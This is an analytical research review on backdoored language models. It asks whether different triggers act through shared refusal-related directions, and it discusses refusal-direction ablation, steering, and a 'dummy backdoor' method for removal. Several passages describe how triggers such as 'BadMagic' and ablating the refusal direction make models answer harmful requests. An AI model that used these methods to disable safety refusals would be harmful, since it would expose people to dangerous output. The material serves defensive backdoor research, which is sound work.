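The idea of a universal perturbation comes from research on image classifiers. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one pattern of pixel changes that would make a network mislabel most images. Their algorithm starts with an empty pattern and goes through a set of images. Whenever the current pattern doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest change that moves that image across a decision boundary, where the network's label changes. If the pattern's magnitude exceeds a set limit, the algorithm shrinks it back to that limit.

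Universal patterns limited to a length of 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical image, changed the labels of 82% to 90% of 50,000 new images in six networks. In one of them, CaffeNet, a random pattern of the same length changed only 10% of the labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that if the decision boundaries near different images were unrelated, a universal pattern would have to be about as long as a random pattern that changes labels, roughly 20,000.

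The estimate assumes that a random pattern must be longer than the distance to the nearest boundary by a factor of the square root of the number of pixel values. Each image has about 150,000 pixel values, and its nearest boundary is typically about 50 away. A pattern of length 2,000 is 40 times that distance, long enough to cross the nearest boundaries of about 1,500 images with unrelated gradients. In CaffeNet, a pattern of this length changed the labels of about 43,000 images. The comparison is rough because a network with 1,000 labels has many boundaries around each image, but the gap is too large for unrelated gradients to explain easily.

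The shared structure had many directions rather than one. For each of many images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the shortest perturbation that changed the label, which points at right angles to the nearest decision boundary. Most of these vectors lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images. A random vector from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind changed the labels of 38% of new images, well above the 10% for random vectors in general but far below the algorithm's 85%. Running the algorithm with the images in a different order also produced different universal patterns, whose cosine similarities were at most 0.1.

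This variety makes defence harder. When the researchers retrained a network on images carrying ten universal patterns, a newly computed pattern still changed 76% of labels, down from 94%, and more rounds of retraining did not lower this further. BEEAR's results look much better, but Zeng and colleagues measured them with the original trigger, which is an easier test than searching for a new δ.

### Curved boundaries

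Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues proved a version of the square-root result in a follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017). If the shortest perturbations that change each input's label all have length 1 and lie in the same m-dimensional subspace, some vector of length about 1.65√m / p changes the label of all but a share p of the inputs. The theorem lets the vector be added to some inputs and subtracted from others. A defender needs a stronger result, because adding δ must push every prompt towards the unwanted answer.

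They also found that this flat-boundary explanation was not enough. In deep networks the subspace has too many dimensions, so the theorem allows perturbations much longer than the ones that actually work. They attributed the difference to curvature. Along certain directions, the boundary bends towards many images at once, so a perturbation crosses it sooner than the linear calculation predicts. They found such directions using only 100 images. In a small network, random vectors from the subspace spanned by these directions changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images, while random vectors from the subspace of shortest perturbations changed fewer.

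If the decision boundary is curved, a short vector can change the output of many prompts while having almost no overlap with their gradients. The vector's short length is therefore weaker evidence that the prompts have similar gradients. Its success would still mean that the prompts have something in common, but this might be that the boundary curves in a similar way near each of them.

Another explanation does not depend on the shape of the boundary. According to the 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Zhang and colleagues found that a network's output for a perturbed image correlates strongly with its output for the perturbation alone, and only weakly with its output for the clean image. They concluded that the perturbation's own features dominate those of the image. If the same happened in a language model, δ would work by overriding the prompt,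 and we could learn little from its success about the path that any trigger takes.

### One vector, many different answers

A universal perturbation can push different inputs towards different answers. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, chose a random target label for each image in a set and searched for one pattern that would produce all of these labels. The search succeeded on every image in sets of up to about 160. Under a linear approximation, this is expected, because a pattern with 150,000 adjustable values has enough freedom to satisfy 160 unrelated conditions.

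Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, did the same with language models. He took up to eight passages of random tokens, gave each a different random continuation, and searched for one perturbation that would make the model produce all eight. He added the perturbation to the vectors of the first few tokens, directly after the model converts text to vectors. The longest continuation that he could force half the time followed a simple rule:

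tokens per passage = κ × f × a / n

Here a is the number of tokens whose vectors he changed, f is the fraction of each vector he could change, n is the number of passages, and κ is a constant for each model. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, κ was about 120, so changing one token's vector could determine about 120 output tokens after one passage, or about 15 after each of eight passages. The search did not penalise long vectors, so the results don't show how short such a vector could be. They show that one vector can control the output of many prompts that share neither a direction nor an answer.

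According to *Semantic Router* (2025), a paper on models that process images and text, Fort's image patterns work only on the images used to find them. Testing a vector on new prompts is therefore useful, because a vector that only satisfies a list of separate conditions should fail on them. The test is not conclusive, because the same paper reports a fixed image perturbation that sends inputs with different meanings to different targets and is not tied to a fixed set of images.

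### How much real prompts agree

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement between prompts directly. The researchers used Llama 2 and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. For every question, they took the hidden state for the answer that showed the behaviour and subtracted the hidden state for the answer that did not. They averaged these differences to get a steering vector, then added it to the model's hidden states on new questions.

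Steering worked better on the sets where the individual differences pointed in nearly the same direction as their average. On the other sets, it was often counterproductive. Across all 36 sets, steering made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between sets. In the linear approximation, the gradients for these prompts have a negative cosine with the steering vector.

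The study measured how closely differences between hidden states agree, not how closely gradients agree, so it tests a condition closely related to the one derived above. It applies more directly to trigger shifts, which are also differences between hidden states, and supports the earlier point that their spread matters as much as their average. A later study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), found that pairing the examples differently changes this measure of agreement but not the average. Measuring the spread of trigger shifts therefore requires comparing each prompt with its own untriggered version.

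### A constant vector with a conditional effect

Besides pushing a model towards one answer, a constant vector can make the model's behaviour depend on the prompt. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied a backdoor task in which a model must choose the risky option when the prompt contains a trigger and the safe option otherwise. They kept the weights of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fixed and trained only one vector, which they added at the last token of every prompt. The model then chose correctly on almost 100% of new examples of the same kind, with and without the trigger.

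Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector works through attention, which copies information between tokens. The last token's hidden state h produces a query q = Wh, where W is a matrix of learned weights, and each earlier token j produces a key kⱼ. The larger the score q · kⱼ, the more information the last token takes from token j. If normalisation is ignored, adding v to h changes the score by (Wv) · kⱼ, which is large for tokens whose keys match Wv and small for the rest. A suitable v therefore makes the last token take more information from the trigger.

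Suppose a prompt has ten tokens with equal scores, so each receives 10% of the attention. Adding v raises the trigger's score by 4 and leaves the others unchanged. The trigger's share becomes e⁴ / (e⁴ + 9), or 86%, where e ≈ 2.718. If the information copied from the trigger favours the risky option, the model now chooses it. In a prompt without the trigger, v changes no scores, so every token keeps its 10%. The linear approximation predicts a share of only 46% for the trigger, because it assumes the share keeps rising at its initial rate.

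Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the last token's queries in the steered model with the original model's. When they did this at every layer, the backdoor stopped working. This shows that the vector's effect depends on the last token's queries, but it doesn't show that those queries match the trigger's key, and they call the evidence preliminary. The steered model also did worse than the original on a related test of whether it could report having a backdoor. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning failed this test too.

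Because v is present with and without the trigger, it cancels when a researcher subtracts one hidden state from the other at the layer where v enters. The trigger shift at that layer is therefore the same as in a clean model. The backdoor appears only in later layers, after attention has copied the trigger's information, so a defender who measured the shift at too early a layer would miss it.

Most steering probably does not work this way. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered three models towards or away from refusing requests while holding all attention shares at their unsteered values. This reduced the effect of steering by only 9% on average, whereas holding the copied information at its unsteered values reduced it by 64%. The difference from the backdoor task makes sense, since making a model refuse every request does not require finding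 anything in the prompt.

Cheng and colleagues also compared steering vectors obtained by three methods in two of the models. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but at least about 90% of the connections between model components that carried the effect of one vector also carried the effect of another. Keeping only the connections that mattered for one vector preserved most of another's effect, while keeping a random set twice as large preserved less than 10%. The experiments covered only one behaviour and one layer in each model, but they show that vectors pointing in quite different directions can act through much the same later computation. A low cosine similarity between the shifts that two triggers cause would therefore not prove that the triggers act through different computations.

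## Does the shift run along the direction that controls refusal?

Different triggers might produce similar shifts because they all act on a mechanism the model already has. A safety-trained chat model already chooses whether to answer or refuse each request, so a backdoor for harmful answers only has to turn refusal off, without teaching the model anything about harmful topics. If refusal depends on one direction in the hidden states, every such trigger can turn it off by pushing against that direction, and a nonsense word and a Shakespearean style would produce similar shifts. Some other backdoors do reuse existing mechanisms. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads that matter most to a language-switching trigger with the ten that matter most to the output language in general, and found three to six heads in both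 lists, depending on the model.

This explanation supports claim (b), that different triggers for the same behaviour shift prompts alike, but only where the behaviour amounts to not refusing. It gives no reason to expect the same shift from a trigger for insecure code, because a model can write insecure code without overcoming a refusal.

### Finding the refusal direction

The evidence for a single direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the hidden states at the template tokens that follow the instruction, where the model has read the whole request but has not begun its answer. For each layer and each of these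 tokens they calculated

r = (average hidden state on harmful instructions) − (average hidden state on harmless instructions)

The calculation is similar to the one for the average trigger shift, except that the two averages come from different prompts rather than from the same prompts with and without a trigger.

A model with 32 layers and five template tokens would yield 160 candidate vectors. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind. They kept the vector that best prevented refusal when removed and caused refusal when added, with little other change in behaviour. They therefore chose r for its effect on refusal, not simply for how well it separates harmful from harmless text.

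To take the direction away, they used directional ablation. With r̂ for r scaled to length 1, each hidden state h becomes

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

If r̂ is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h is (3, 1, 2), their dot product is 2.6, and removing the component along r̂ gives h′ = (1.44, −1.08, 2). They did this at every layer and every token so that the model could never represent the direction. To add the direction, they added r at its original length to every token's hidden state, but only at the layer r came from.

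Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench test set. Ablating r sharply reduced refusals, and a separate safety classifier rated many of the answers as unsafe. Adding r made the models refuse most of 100 harmless instructions. One Gemma model refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The direction doesn't fully control refusal. Arditi and colleagues removed it from the weights of several models, which is mathematically equivalent to ablation, and tested them on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another test set. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 79% of them. The Llama 2 model of the same size complied with 80% when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) but only 23% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines. For the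 largest Llama 2 model, the figures were 63% and 4%. In Llama 2, which Zeng and colleagues used for seven of their eight backdoored models, something besides this direction can evidently keep the model refusing.

### What the explanation implies for BEEAR

If one direction controls refusal on every harmful request, the gradients that determine how far each prompt has to move all point roughly along −r̂. A single vector along −r̂ would then switch the model from refusing to complying on all of these requests, and BEEAR's search should find a δ close to that vector.

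But the search should also find this δ in a model with no backdoor, since every safety-trained model has a refusal direction. The δ would then come from the safety training, and finding it would give no evidence about a trigger. Training against it could still defeat a trigger that pushes in some other direction, as in the earlier example of a refusal score. Zeng and colleagues note that their drift resembles the refusal direction but don't measure the resemblance.

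### Triggered requests move towards harmless ones

Li, Han and colleagues (July 2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted backdoors in 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 so that the triggers "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024" would elicit harmful answers. They used 50 JailbreakBench requests to plant the backdoors and another 50 to test them. To see where triggered requests end up, they compared the Llama 2 model's hidden states on harmless requests, harmful requests and harmful requests with a trigger.

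At layer 1, harmful requests with and without the trigger lay close together and far from the harmless ones. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests had moved away from the other harmful requests and towards the harmless ones. At layer 31, they were on average more similar to harmless requests than to harmful ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger makes the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless.

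A push against the refusal direction would produce this result, since r runs from the harmless average to the harmful average. But a request can also end up nearer to the harmless average than to the harmful one when most of its shift is in other directions. Suppose the harmless average is (0, 0, 0), the harmful average is (4, 0, 0), and the trigger moves a request from the harmful average to (1, 0, 9). The request is now 9.1 from the harmless average and 9.5 from the harmful one, but the cosine similarity between its shift and −r̂ is 0.32. Li and colleagues did not project the shifts onto a refusal direction, so their result is consistent with both this case and a shift straight along −r̂.

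Layer 31 is also close to the output, where hidden states largely reflect the words the model is about to write. The model answers both triggered and harmless requests but refuses untriggered harmful ones, so the hidden states of triggered and harmless requests would be somewhat similar there whatever the trigger did earlier. This objection applies less to the movement at layers 11 and 21.

Models without a backdoor can end up in the same region. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave an ordinary Llama 3.1 model questions about hazardous subjects, either as open questions or in multiple-choice form. At layer 11, the hidden states had the following cosine similarities with the refusal direction:

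| Prompt | Cosine similarity with refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | about 0.03 |
| Hazardous questions, multiple choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
| The same questions, open-ended | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Clearly harmful prompts | about 0.34 |

The model refused the open questions in the table most of the time, but almost never refused them in multiple-choice form. When the researchers switched off the ten attention heads that most favoured the answer letters, the probability that the model would begin a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%, while switching off random heads changed little. The effect was weaker in a Qwen model. Choosing a letter seems to have interfered with refusal before it could build up. A backdoor might work similarly, if its learned response takes over before refusal builds up. Its triggered prompts would then lie near the harmless ones even though the trigger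 had never pushed against the refusal direction.

### Other words that set off the backdoor

Li and colleagues also report that words other than the planted trigger set off the backdoor, and conclude that its effect is largely independent of the trigger's wording. However, all their alternative triggers are pieces of the planted one, made by cutting letters or words from one end. The table gives a selection, with the share of the 50 test requests that each model answered:

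| Text added to the request | Llama 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" (planted) | 70% | 50% |
| "Magic" | 36% | 18% |
| "gic" | 32% | 6% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" (planted) | 66% | 38% |
| "OpenAI" | 64% | 44% |
| "AI" | 42% | 22% |
| "Current year: 2024" (planted) | 66% | 58% |
| "year: 2024" | 60% | 42% |
| "2024" | 54% | 32% |

These results show that a backdoor can respond to part of its trigger, which agrees with the Microsoft study in which a single token of a longer trigger often sufficed. They don't show that unrelated words work, because Li and colleagues give no success rate for requests with no trigger or with an unrelated word. Some of the 32% success rate for "gic" in Llama 2 may therefore come from fine-tuning having weakened refusal generally. The trigger's position also matters more than they suggest, since "Discussing OpenAI" worked on 66% of requests at the start of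 the prompt in Llama 2 but on only 18% at the end.

Their defence provides more relevant evidence. It searches for three-token strings that make the model's response to a harmful request resemble its response to a harmless one. It then finds the neurons that behave unusually when these strings are present and reduces those neurons' influence. Changing about 0.1% of neurons cut attack success by more than 95% in relative terms across six models. If the strings were unrelated to the planted triggers, the strings and triggers must have relied on some of the same neurons. The search may instead have found pieces of the planted triggers, which would make the result less surprising.

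### Measuring the overlap directly

Kim and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between a backdoor's direction and the refusal direction, because their method for removing a known backdoor has to leave refusal intact. Unlike Arditi and colleagues, they computed the refusal direction from harmful requests only, so that the harmfulness of the request largely cancels out. They subtracted the average hidden state over compliant answers from the average over refusals. They then added three more directions, which capture the largest remaining differences between refusals and compliant answers.

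The table shows how closely each backdoor's direction matches the refusal direction alone, and how closely it matches the best direction in the space that all four span. The figures are averages over layers 12 to 34 for backdoors with the trigger "BadMagic", and they ignore sign.

| What the backdoor makes the model do | Gemma, one direction | Gemma, four | Qwen, one direction | Qwen, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
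| Insult the user | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Insert a secret key into code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refuse harmless requests | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

A random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.01 against one direction and 0.03 against four. All the backdoors therefore overlap with refusal more than chance would predict, but only the refusal backdoor lies mostly within the refusal space. This is unsurprising, because the averages cover the tokens of the response, and the triggered response is itself a refusal. (Another passage of the paper gives 0.73 instead of 0.86 for the Qwen refusal backdoor.)

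Even this backdoor had a signal outside the refusal space. In Gemma, triggered responses extended as far into that space as responses to harmful requests, but the two groups were separated along the backdoor's direction. To isolate the trigger's contribution, Kim and colleagues remeasured that direction using the same response text after triggered and untriggered prompts. After they removed it from the weights, again sparing the refusal directions, the backdoor's success rate fell to 0–6.5% in Gemma and 11.5–15.5% in Qwen, depending on the trigger. So the trigger appears to write a signal outside the refusal space that later layers need to produce the refusal. Refusal backdoors are the hardest type for their method to remove. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also reports that they resist suppression, probably because they overlap with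 normal safety mechanisms.

Removing a backdoor's direction can weaken refusal even when that direction has a small cosine similarity with the main refusal direction. In Gemma, the similarity for the insult backdoor is only 0.11, yet removing its direction without protecting refusal increased the share of harmful requests the model answered by 14 percentage points. Protecting the main refusal direction reduced the increase only to 11.6 points, while the full method, which protects all four refusal directions, reduced it to 5.8.

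The refusal explanation concerns backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, and none of Kim and colleagues' backdoors did this. No published study appears to report the cosine similarity between the trigger shift of such a backdoor and the refusal direction. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest measurement. At the last layer of a Llama 2 model, a trigger for harmful answers lowered the hidden state's component along the refusal direction in 95 of 100 pairs of prompts, by about 4% on average. The refusal explanation predicts a drop, but calculating the cosine similarity also requires the length of the whole shift. The drop was about 3 units, so the cosine similarity would be about −0.6 if the shift was 5 units long and about −0.06 if it was 50 units long.

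### A cone of refusal directions

Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for directions that meet two conditions. Adding more of the direction must steadily raise the probability of refusal, and removing it must make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

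They then looked for sets of perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N for which every mixture

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero

also meets these conditions. The mixtures form a cone. The researchers tested 256 random vectors from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tried. As they added dimensions, the weakest vectors became less effective, especially in smaller models.

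A cone weakens the prediction that triggers converge without removing it. Two triggers could both turn refusal off by pushing against b₁ and b₂ respectively, which are at right angles. But directions within a cone can't be opposed to each other, and most are fairly similar. Two random directions from a five-dimensional cone have an average cosine similarity of about 0.7, compared with near zero for two random directions in the whole space. Shifts that run against the cone should therefore usually resemble one another, but a defender can't assume that any particular pair will. Training a backdoor also may not pick a direction at random.

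Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction early in the model weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. They therefore searched for directions whose strength does not change in any layer when the others are removed, and found several. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, removing four or more of these together turned off refusal more effectively than removing the standard refusal direction. They concluded that several independent mechanisms control refusal. Different triggers could therefore turn refusal off through different mechanisms.

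A gradient search can find directions that work without showing that the model uses them on real inputs. Wollschläger and colleagues partly answered this concern by finding text that strongly reduced one of the independent directions and made the model comply with 36% of harmful requests. Kim and colleagues' interventions point the same way and include a comparison with random changes. They took 128 harmful requests that each model had refused and removed refusal directions at a single layer:

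| Intervention | Refusals, Gemma | Refusals, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 96% |
| Remove the main refusal direction | 48% | 70% |
| Remove the three additional directions | 27% | 59% |
| Remove all four | 18% | 44% |
| Random change as large as removing all four | 56% to 81% | 73% to 81% |

Together, the three additional directions mattered more than the main one. Refusals fell less than in Arditi and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because those removed the direction at every layer.

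### Judging harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues found their direction by taking the difference between averages for harmful and harmless requests, so it could mix a judgement that a request is harmful with the tendency to refuse it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction. Steering along the first made models interpret harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the second tended to produce refusals without changing that judgement. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a study of safety in 18 languages, locates the harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and the refusal direction at the template tokens after it.

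A trigger could therefore produce harmful answers in two ways. It could make the request look harmless to the model, so that refusal never starts, or it could leave the model's judgement of harm intact and block the refusal. The two shifts would run along different directions and might be largest at different tokens, so a perturbation that imitates one might not resemble the other.

The evidence about which route backdoors take is mixed. Li and colleagues found that triggered requests move towards harmless ones, which suggests that the request comes to look harmless. But Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal judgement of harm. Attackers often plant backdoors through similar fine-tuning, so a backdoored model may still represent the request as harmful. Ifebi and colleagues found a similar separation without triggers. In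 languages such as Hindi and Turkish, models often complied with harmful requests even though a simple classifier could still tell from their hidden states that the requests were harmful. *HARC* (2026) describes jailbreaks in general as suppressing one or both directions before the model starts its answer.

Comparing a trigger's shift with both directions would help to settle this, but the harmfulness direction is hard to use for this comparison. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, a prompt's position along the harmfulness direction depended largely on which token ended the instruction. A trigger at the end of the prompt changes that token, so it could appear to change the judgement of harm when it had changed only the last word or punctuation mark.

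### Different refusals, similar effects

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories, including requests for hateful content or help with crimes, requests beyond the model's abilities, questions too vague to answer and harmless requests that sound harmful. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles. Most of the directions were computed by subtracting the same average over harmless prompts. This gives them a common component, which may make the refusals look more similar than they are.

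Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. As the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. To see why, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a small number of active features. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, and other features specific to a category or style.

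Like the steering vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared, two trigger shifts with a cosine similarity of 0.5 could therefore still act through the same mechanism. However, the steering vectors had similar effects partly because the steering was strong. The researchers generally chose strengths that made the model refuse at least 90% of harmful requests, and refusal rates that high leave little room for the effects to differ.

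The differences reappeared when Joad and colleagues removed a direction instead of adding one. Removing the direction for safety refusals nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. Only a direction computed from all 11 categories reduced refusals broadly. A trigger for harmful answers also has to turn refusal off, so removing a direction is a closer comparison than adding one. These results suggest that a shift that stops safety refusals need not stop other kinds.

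## Do different triggers for the same behaviour produce the same shift?

If all triggers for harmful answers work by turning off refusal, two unrelated triggers in one model should shift its hidden states in similar directions, which is claim (b). Testing this requires a model with at least two triggers, which Zeng and colleagues did not have. Iwahana and colleagues planted triggers in pairs and compared the average shift each one caused.

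### Six triggers of three kinds

All six triggers made a model answer harmful requests.

| Kind | First trigger | Second trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted string | "BadMagic" | "gaojgajsgdiajitutapweiugmal" |
| Writing style | the Bible | Shakespeare |
| Sentence pattern | a subordinate clause, a comma, then the main clause | a question opening with a word such as "how" or "when" |

The trigger strings go at a random place in the request. The other two kinds of trigger have no string to insert, so a second language model rewrites the whole request in the chosen style or pattern.

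For each pair of triggers, Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned one model on both. They calculated the cosine similarity between the two average trigger shifts at every layer. Both averages come from the same model, so they share a coordinate system.

In the early layers, the similarity between the shifts varied with the kind of trigger. From the middle layers on, two triggers of the same kind produced shifts with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. Triggers of different kinds, such as "BadMagic" and Shakespearean English, still reached 0.6 to 0.8, far above the 0.01 or so expected by chance.

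These similarities are high enough for one vector to resemble all six shifts. Suppose every pair had a cosine of 0.7. Scale each shift to length 1 and average them. The average then has a cosine with each shift of

√( (1 + 5 × 0.7) / 6 ) ≈ 0.87

This calculation treats the six shifts as if they came from one model, whereas Iwahana and colleagues measured different pairs in different fine-tuned models.

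### What the cosine leaves out

Cosine similarity ignores length, so two triggers could shift the hidden state in the same direction by very different amounts. It also compares average shifts, which can agree even when the shifts on individual prompts vary widely.

The part that two shifts share may not be the part that changes the answer. In the three-number model, the shifts (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Suppose the first number only indicates that the text is unusual, and raising either the second or the third number turns refusal off. The two shifts are then very similar, but the first turns refusal off through the second number and the other through the third.

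Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested how well cosines predict effects. In four models, Raj built steering vectors for seven behaviours, such as refusal and flattering agreement, then added each vector and recorded the change in the other six behaviours. Across 1,176 measurements, the cosine between two vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of one on the other's behaviour. The correlation between the size of the cosine and the size of the effect, ignoring signs, was only 0.04. The effects were small, averaging at most about 3.6 percentage points at any depth, which left little to predict. The vectors also stood for different behaviours, whereas the triggers above share one. Even with these limits, the results suggest that a high cosine is a reason to try an intervention but can't replace it.

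### Similar answers may explain similar shifts

At the last token of the prompt, the model prepares the first word of its answer. Either trigger switches the model from refusing to complying, so both shifts at this token include that change, whatever the triggers did in earlier layers. Iwahana and colleagues raise a version of this objection and test it in two ways, using "BadMagic" and the random string planted together in a Llama 3.1 model.

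Iwahana and colleagues first looked for requests on which the two triggers led to different answers. A separate model scored how similar the answers were in meaning, and only 4 of 99 pairs fell below the threshold of 0.65. In one of the four, a request for a script that creates fake social media accounts, one trigger led to a description of the script and the other to code. The two triggers' shifts on these four requests remained similar in the middle and later layers. Iwahana and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence because there are just four examples. A larger problem is that describing the script and writing it are both ways of complying, so both shifts still include the change from refusing to complying.

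The second test is better. It used greedy coordinate gradient, the token search that Zeng and colleagues had adapted, to find a suffix that makes the model answer harmful requests without either trigger. It then compared the shifts on 16 requests, chosen because the suffix and both triggers produced answers with similarity scores of at least 0.85. The two triggers' shifts resembled each other more than either resembled the suffix's shift, especially in the middle and later layers. If similar answers fully explained why the triggers' shifts resemble each other, the suffix should have caused much the same shift.

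So the two triggers share something that an ordinary jailbreak lacks. This may come from how Iwahana and colleagues planted them. They trained both at once using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The addition can write to only a few directions in each layer, so two backdoors learned together may overlap because they have little room to differ. Both triggers are also inserted strings, and neither test pairs a string with a style. The 0.6 to 0.8 across kinds of trigger, which matters most for claim (b), therefore remains open to the objection.

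The objection is weaker in the middle layers than near the output, because inputs that lead to the same kind of output can have quite different hidden states through much of the network. In a model that switches from English to French after a Latin phrase, simple classifiers still label the triggered hidden states as English through the mid-to-late layers, according to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026).

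### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Iwahana and colleagues then moved from comparing shifts to changing the model. If two backdoors share a mechanism, damaging one should damage the other. A defender can plant a "dummy" backdoor whose trigger is known, train it away, and hope that the unknown backdoor goes with it. For a model that someone else has already backdoored, the method has two steps:

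1. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers. Add 200 harmful requests without the word, paired with refusals, so that the model's general safety survives.
2. Fine-tune it on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", now paired with refusals.

The defender never sees the unknown trigger but has to know what behaviour it causes. Both steps together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

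Iwahana and colleagues gave each model 99 harmful requests with the unknown trigger and counted the attack as successful whenever the answer had no typical refusal phrase. The table shows the success rates before and after the procedure. For Llama 3.1, it also shows a control in which they trained the model on refusals without planting a dummy.

| Unknown trigger | Llama 3.1, dummy | Llama 3.1, refusals only | Qwen 2.5, dummy | Mistral, dummy |
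|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% → 1.0% | 83.8% → 57.6% | 84.8% → 1.0% | 77.8% → 0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% → 7.1% | 92.9% → 87.9% | 87.9% → 3.0% | 86.9% → 1.0% |
| Question pattern | 77.8% → 2.0% | 77.8% → 24.2% | 74.7% → 1.0% | 54.5% → 0% |

Each figure comes from a single run, but the effect is large and consistent enough that this matters little. Scores on MT-Bench, which tests everyday helpfulness, rose slightly in Llama and in most Qwen runs, and fell by about half a point in Mistral.

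The method also works for a defender who trains a model on data that may be poisoned. This defender mixes the dummy examples into the training data, so the model learns both backdoors at once, and then removes the dummy. In this setting, Iwahana and colleagues also tried models with three unknown backdoors at once, and a distributed trigger made of two separate pieces, "2024" and the random string:

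| Requests | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three backdoors: random string | 82.8% → 0% | 71.7% → 0% | 63.6% → 2.0% |
| Three backdoors: Shakespearean style | 96.0% → 3.0% | 89.9% → 4.0% | 87.9% → 2.0% |
| Three backdoors: question pattern | 65.7% → 0% | 56.6% → 0% | 60.6% → 1.0% |
| Three backdoors: no trigger | 14.1% → 0% | 42.4% → 0% | 23.2% → 1.0% |
| Distributed trigger | 65.7% → 0% | 49.5% → 1.0% | 32.3% → 0% |

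Removing one dummy disabled all three unknown backdoors. These backdoors were not very clean, since the Qwen model already answered 42.4% of harmful requests without a trigger.

The choice of dummy mattered little, since a Bible-style or sentence-pattern dummy also reduced every unknown trigger to 6% or less. The method worked in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. It also worked in a small Qwen model whose backdoors Iwahana and colleagues planted by updating all the weights, so LoRA is not essential to the removal. They report no cosines for the small model.

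### Did the backdoors share a mechanism?

Another possible explanation is that the second step teaches the model to refuse harmful requests in general, even when they look strange. This would defeat any trigger for harmful answers, whether or not the triggers share a mechanism.

Some of the evidence for this explanation comes from the models before the dummy went in. Iwahana and colleagues measured how these models responded to "BadMagic", a trigger that none of them had yet been trained on. Each cell gives the success rate with no trigger, then with "BadMagic":

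| Backdoor already in the model | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 5.1%, 33.3% | 14.1%, 34.3% | 4.0%, 12.1% |
| Shakespearean style | 2.0%, 9.1% | 10.1%, 8.1% | 8.1%, 9.1% |
| Question pattern | 3.0%, 5.1% | 23.2%, 23.2% | 3.0%, 9.1% |

A model trained on one nonsense string partly responds to another. However, the nonsense string "BadMagic" had little effect on models with a style or sentence-pattern backdoor. Different kinds of trigger may therefore produce similar hidden states in later layers, but the model still has to learn to recognise each kind separately.

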